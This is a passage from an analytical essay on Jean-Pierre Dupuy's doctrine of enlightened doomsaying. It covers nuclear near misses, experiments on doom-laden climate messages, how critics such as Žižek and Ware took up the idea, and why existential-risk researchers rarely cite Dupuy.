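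If deterrence is so fragile, there must be another reason why no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said that "we lucked out". Pelopidas has tried to define this luck precisely, as a crisis ending well because of factors outside the participants' control, such as disobedience or equipment that fails at the right moment. During the Cuban crisis, four Soviet submarines near the island each carried a nuclear torpedo, and American ships dropped depth charges to force them to the surface. One submarine lost contact with Moscow, and some witnesses say its crew loaded the torpedo into a tube, though accounts differ.

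The other well-known case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty near Moscow on 26 September 1983. His screen showed five incoming missiles. He waited, then reported a false alarm, and he was right. Some experts say he merely used his judgement within the protocol. Pelopidas disagrees, because the Soviet leaders would have had about eight minutes to decide and Petrov used up some of them. Optimists reply that the leaders would not have retaliated anyway, and Pelopidas accepts that this needs more research.

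Pelopidas writes in the abstract of a later article, *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), that political and military leaders have long acknowledged nuclear luck, but scholars have not accounted for it. He argues in the interview that this is because security scholars are supposed to give policy advice and have none to give about a crisis that nobody could have managed, so they redescribe luck as skilful risk management.

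Dupuy takes luck seriously too, but finds it a weak explanation, because we cannot tell whether chance averted the near misses or caused them. He adds that our luck will run out one day, comparing it to a coin that keeps coming up heads. But a long run of heads does not make tails more likely on the next throw. Wilson's argument from a continuing yearly risk is better. Dupuy also doubts that deterrence kept the peace, since states have seldom practised it in its pure form, which would require them to give up missile defence.

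These doubts weaken Dupuy's own model. If the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 in large part through luck, those decades are poor evidence that living with a fated catastrophe makes people careful.

### Necessity, fatalism and the will to act

Dupuy insists that the necessity of a catastrophe "in no way amounts to fatalism". A fatalist thinks that nothing anyone does makes a difference, whereas Dupuy leaves people free to delay the catastrophe. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but his own example of Oedipus blurs it, because that story is fatalistic in the ordinary sense. Someone told that a disaster is necessary may well conclude that nothing they do makes a difference, as in the story of Oedipus, and miss that they can delay it.

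Warnings of certain doom can also just be wrong. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. They did not, and no nuclear war followed that decade. Snow's prediction therefore can't be defended as Jonah's can, as a warning that averted disaster because people heeded it.

Dupuy wants people to coordinate around one shared image of the future, but Shores points out that those who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in. Some may even expect to escape the consequences. Shores repeats an anecdote from the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men had invited to talk about the future of technology. One was building an underground bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed. For such people the catastrophe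 is credible but not repulsive enough. Shores fears that everyone else will lose heart when they see how strong the opposition is. Every proposal for collective action on climate meets this problem, but it is worse for Dupuy's because his proposal depends so heavily on the shared belief and he doesn't explain how rivals would come to hold it.

Dupuy concedes that enlightened doomsaying is "not a blueprint for political action". Shores reports Pelopidas's criticism that Dupuy never translates the doctrine into politics. Although the doctrine was meant to end complacency, people who see how hard it would be to apply may do nothing and hope that luck or some future solution will save them.

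Whether belief in disaster spurs action is partly an empirical question. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that talk of doom encourages fatalism, citing a 2013 survey of about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who published the survey in 2015, found that 54 per cent put the risk of our way of life ending within a century at 50 per cent or more. About half agreed that the future looked grim, so people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. But almost 80 per cent agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life. Many people must have agreed with both statements, so the survey supports Pinker less clearly than he suggests. It also cannot show whether pessimism caused either attitude.

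Experiments address the question more directly. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented facts about climate damage in a "doom and gloom" style taken from the media. It raised people's willingness to share climate information, which takes almost no effort, by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. Participants could also do a tedious task to have trees planted, but none of the interventions increased the effort they put into it, and several reduced it.

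An older and much smaller experiment concerns disbelief, the problem Dupuy set out to solve. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave 97 Berkeley undergraduates an article on global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions. The apocalyptic ending made students more sceptical about global warming, especially those who believed strongly that the world is just. If that result holds more widely, frightening forecasts can increase the disbelief they are meant to overcome.

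None of these studies tests Dupuy's proposal. A gloomy article describes what may happen, whereas Dupuy wants people to regard the catastrophe as already part of their future and as something they can still put off. A direct test would give one group that message and another group an ordinary warning with the same facts, then measure how much effort each group made.

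## Who took the idea up in English, and did existential-risk writers?

Most people who have discussed enlightened doomsaying in English are philosophers, political theorists or scholars of culture, and they disagree mainly about its politics. The best known, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, read Dupuy in French and passed the idea on to his large English readership in *In Defense of Lost Causes* (2008), 14 years before Dupuy's founding book came out in English translation. Žižek asks people to accept the catastrophe as their destiny, look back at the present from a point after it, and then act to change that destiny.

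Žižek adds a programme that Dupuy never proposed. To meet the ecological crisis, he wants the same limits on consumption for everyone, harsh punishment for those who break them, and large collective decisions that override the market. He also differs from Dupuy on metaphysics. His view that an act can change destiny implies that the future was open, whereas Dupuy holds that the future is fixed and people can only postpone the catastrophe or reduce it to an accident. Elsewhere Žižek discusses doomsaying in a religious setting, which fits, since Dupuy explains the idea through Noah and Jonah.

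Ware (2022), in *Beginning Again at the End*, also writes from the left, but he calls Dupuy's proposal a dead end. He doubts that people who regard a catastrophe as fate will do anything about it, especially if they can only hope to keep postponing it. Ware wants a different society, and he calls Dupuy's politics "liberal and survivalist" because endless postponement offers only the hope of "preserving what already is".

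This criticism resembles Pelopidas's complaint that Dupuy never turned the doctrine into politics. It is fair to projected time, which contains no picture of a better society, but less fair to Dupuy himself. In his Stanford talk, Dupuy says that the rich countries' way of life is doomed and could hardly last another half-century, and that they cannot expect poorer countries to avoid their model of growth unless they abandon it themselves. He thinks the privileged part of the world must either shut itself off behind ever stronger defences or help invent a way of living that all of humanity could share. He is calling for a transformed society, though he doesn't derive this demand from his theory of time.

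Ware also argues that the catastrophe has already arrived, citing the coronavirus pandemic and the recurring disasters linked to climate change. He compares the doomsayer to a patient who has forgotten the breakdown that put them in treatment and dreads it as if it were still to come. The comparison works fairly well for climate change, where the harm builds up over decades, but not for nuclear war, Dupuy's own template, which has not happened and which people can still prevent. Instead of prophecy, Ware wants revolution as the German critic Walter Benjamin pictured it, with the passengers on a runaway train reaching for the emergency brake.

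Other readers have been less partisan. Garnet Kindervater, a political theorist, explains Dupuy's ideas in detail and compares them with other political theories of catastrophe. Readers can find the comparison useful without accepting projected time.

Simmons (2016), in *Reasoning the Disaster*, uses as an epigraph, without the surrounding argument, a sentence from *The Mark of the Sacred* saying that a catastrophe that does not occur will always remain something that could have occurred. Readers will probably take this for Dupuy's considered view. But in the Stanford talk, Dupuy uses nearly the same sentence to describe ordinary prevention in occurring time, the picture he wants to replace.

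Other French books on catastrophe appeared in English in the same years, including Bruno Latour's *Facing Gaia* (2017) and Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens's *How Everything Can Collapse* (2020). Their publication alone is not evidence that English readers took the idea of projected time from them.

### What reviewers made of the translations

Publishers gave English readers little reason to expect a theory of risk. Stanford University Press called Dupuy the prophet of enlightened doomsaying, but it presented *The Mark of the Sacred* as a book about religion and reason. Michigan State University Press put *How to Think About Catastrophe* in a series on Girard's subjects, violence and mimesis (imitation).

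*Publishers Weekly* (2013) filed its review of *The Mark of the Sacred* under religion. The reviewer found Dupuy "highly polemical" and thought he left out alternative viewpoints, but called his argument heady enough to make readers reconsider the foundations of modern society.

In *The Mark of the Sacred by Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, Kølle reads Dupuy's book as being about limits. A wolf marks its territory to keep others out, but religious people, on Kølle's account of Dupuy, also draw boundaries to restrain themselves. Kølle connects the loss of such limits to what Günther Anders called the Promethean discrepancy, in which people can now make far more than they can feel or imagine, with results that include nuclear weapons and global warming.

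In his review, Kølle complains that Dupuy "constantly defers or postpones the essential", then partly excuses him, saying that nobody can put the sacred directly into words. Kølle does not mention doomsaying or Dupuy's theory of projected time, although the book contains Anders's parable of Noah.

Childs, reviewing *How to Think About Catastrophe* in 2025, does engage with that theory and finds little to criticise. He is most impressed by a chapter on technology, which develops a conjecture by the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster that the more rigidly individuals are tied to one another, the more the whole seems to them to act independently, beyond anyone's control. If investors all copy one another, for example, each experiences the market as an outside force, though it consists only of their own actions. Childs applies this to climate policy, where officials count on technologies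 that do not yet exist while pursuing the growth that caused the damage.

His one substantial request is for a clearer account of how natural, human-caused and hybrid catastrophes differ. Dupuy partly addresses this in his book on tsunamis, which shows how people mistake one kind for another. But hybrids matter a good deal for Dupuy's theory, since a flood made worse by warming has both natural and human causes.

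Childs and Ware disagree about Dupuy's main practical claim. Childs writes that his model offers a way to break the paralysis over climate change, while Ware sees no reason why belief in fate should move anyone to act. Neither offers evidence about how people respond, so on that question their reviews add nothing to the experiments on gloomy messages.

### Dupuy and the study of existential risk

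The study of existential risk took shape at about the same time as Dupuy's theory. In 2002, the year of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide the field into three waves. Members of the first were transhumanists, who hoped technology would turn humans into something better. The second wave, which gave great weight to the far future, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can. Researchers in the third work with neighbouring fields such as disaster studies and pay more attention to global systems.

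Dupuy drew on existential-risk writing early on. He opened his 2005 Stanford talk with Martin Rees's fifty-fifty estimate, then cited the American computer scientist Bill Joy. In a much-discussed article of 2000, Joy had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Dupuy introduced him as "anything but an irresponsible leftist", which suggests that he wanted sources his audience could not dismiss. He did not adopt their reasoning. He then gave his own reasons for pessimism, which were the end of cheap fossil fuels, the instability of the regions that hold them, and climate change.

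Dupuy may also have made Rees sound gloomier than he was. He presents Rees's estimate as being about whether humankind will survive the century, whereas Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, give it as the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100. The second claim is much weaker, because a collapse could leave many people alive.

Existential-risk writers seem to have taken little from Dupuy in return. The most telling case is Cremer and Kemp, who attack the field's dominant approach on grounds that Dupuy partly shares. They think its calculations give a false sense of certainty where nobody has good information about the probabilities, but they never mention Dupuy in their text or its 190 notes.

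Woods and Schuster, in *Calamity Theory* (2021), criticise existential-risk studies for mixing utilitarian ethics, statistical risk analysis and transhumanism. In one chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they discuss Hans Jonas at length and read his *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Dupuy's starting point, as a critique of transhumanism, but they do not mention Dupuy. They also consider how a future extinction might change the meaning of the present. This resembles Dupuy's projected time, but they draw the idea from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard and from Ray Brassier. In Lyotard's dialogue, one speaker holds that the coming death of the sun already makes human struggles futile, whereas Dupuy wants the future catastrophe to have the opposite effect.

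Beard and Torres do not mention Dupuy in their survey of the field's forerunners in fiction, though one would hardly expect them to. They exclude the story of Noah because, they say, flood myths belong to religion and end with humanity surviving, while the field studies disasters that are total, irreversible and governed by the laws of nature. Anders's Noah would partly meet these criteria, since he expects the flood to leave no survivors.

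Searches of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people debate existential risk, turn up no sustained discussion of Dupuy either. Such searches can miss comments and passing mentions, so they indicate at most that people there do not refer to him regularly. Book-length histories such as Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* and Torres's *Human Extinction* are more likely to cite him, and a few texts are not enough evidence that the whole field has overlooked him.

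### Why the uptake may be thin

The most obvious explanation is a difference in method. Much of the field compares risks by expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp give an example from Bostrom that starts with a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people could come to exist, or 10⁵² expected lives. Lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then gain 10³² expected lives, vastly more than the billion lives Bostrom compares it with.

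Dupuy rejects this kind of calculation for singular catastrophes, along with the cost-benefit analysis behind the precautionary principle. He thinks such analysis always favours carrying on while a tipping point is far away, and that close to one, the only sensible rule is not to cross it under any circumstances. He sees risk managers' calm calculations as a symptom of humanity's capacity "to resign itself to the intolerable".

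That last remark is hard to apply to Bostrom, whose expected-value calculation leads him to rank existential risk above almost everything else. Such a calculation can justify extreme effort against a danger that will probably never materialise, and if anything it justifies too much. Cremer and Kemp point to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that the calculation favours handing over the wallet.

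Method cannot fully explain this, because critics of expected value have not turned to Dupuy either. Timing probably mattered too. Bostrom's founding papers and *Calamity Theory* all appeared before *How to Think About Catastrophe* came out in English, and the earlier translations were presented as books on religion, economics or evil. Cremer and Kemp observe that analytic moral philosophers dominate the top of the field, and few such philosophers would look for a theory of risk in a book on the sacred. None of these writers says why they do not cite Dupuy, so these explanations are conjecture.

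Cremer and Kemp would also have reason to resist the doctrine if they considered it. They object to researchers who treat the development of dangerous technologies as inevitable, because those researchers then neglect bans and moratoriums. One of their counterexamples is weather modification, which the United States used as a weapon in the Vietnam War. A 1976 convention seems to have curtailed further research. Dupuy declares a catastrophe inevitable so that people will act to prevent it, but policymakers could easily accept that it is inevitable and miss the call to prevent it.

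Cremer and Kemp also worry about how governments use fear. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They cite research on natural disasters which found that the more emergency powers a government used, the more people died, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. Žižek's programme of harsh punishments illustrates the danger, because he derives it from the premise that catastrophe is our destiny.

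However, their evidence supports one of Dupuy's complaints. He says that experts on energy and climate tell governments what is coming but keep it from the public for fear of causing a panic. Cremer and Kemp report that disaster researchers regard mass panic as a myth and consider panic among elites the real risk. If those researchers are right, the experts have less reason to keep silent than they think.

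### Advice on a 1 per cent risk

Suppose a policymaker learns of a 1 per cent chance that a catastrophe this century will kill all eight billion people alive. An adviser who compares expected losses would put the loss at 80 million lives. A measure that halved the risk would save 40 million lives in expectation, and the policymaker could weigh that against its cost and other uses of the money. If the adviser also counted the future generations who would never exist, the case for acting would be far stronger.

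Dupuy would tell the policymaker not to rely on the 1 per cent, because people would count on the other 99. He would ask the policymaker to treat the catastrophe as part of the future and do now what people would later wish they had done. The first adviser could reply, as with Lewis's tiger, that a real chance of disaster is reason enough to act.

The first kind of advice depends on a number that may be little more than a guess, and on a policymaker who responds to numbers. Dupuy's advice does not depend on the number, but it also does not indicate how much to spend. If the policymaker faced two such catastrophes and could work on only one, his advice would apply equally to both.
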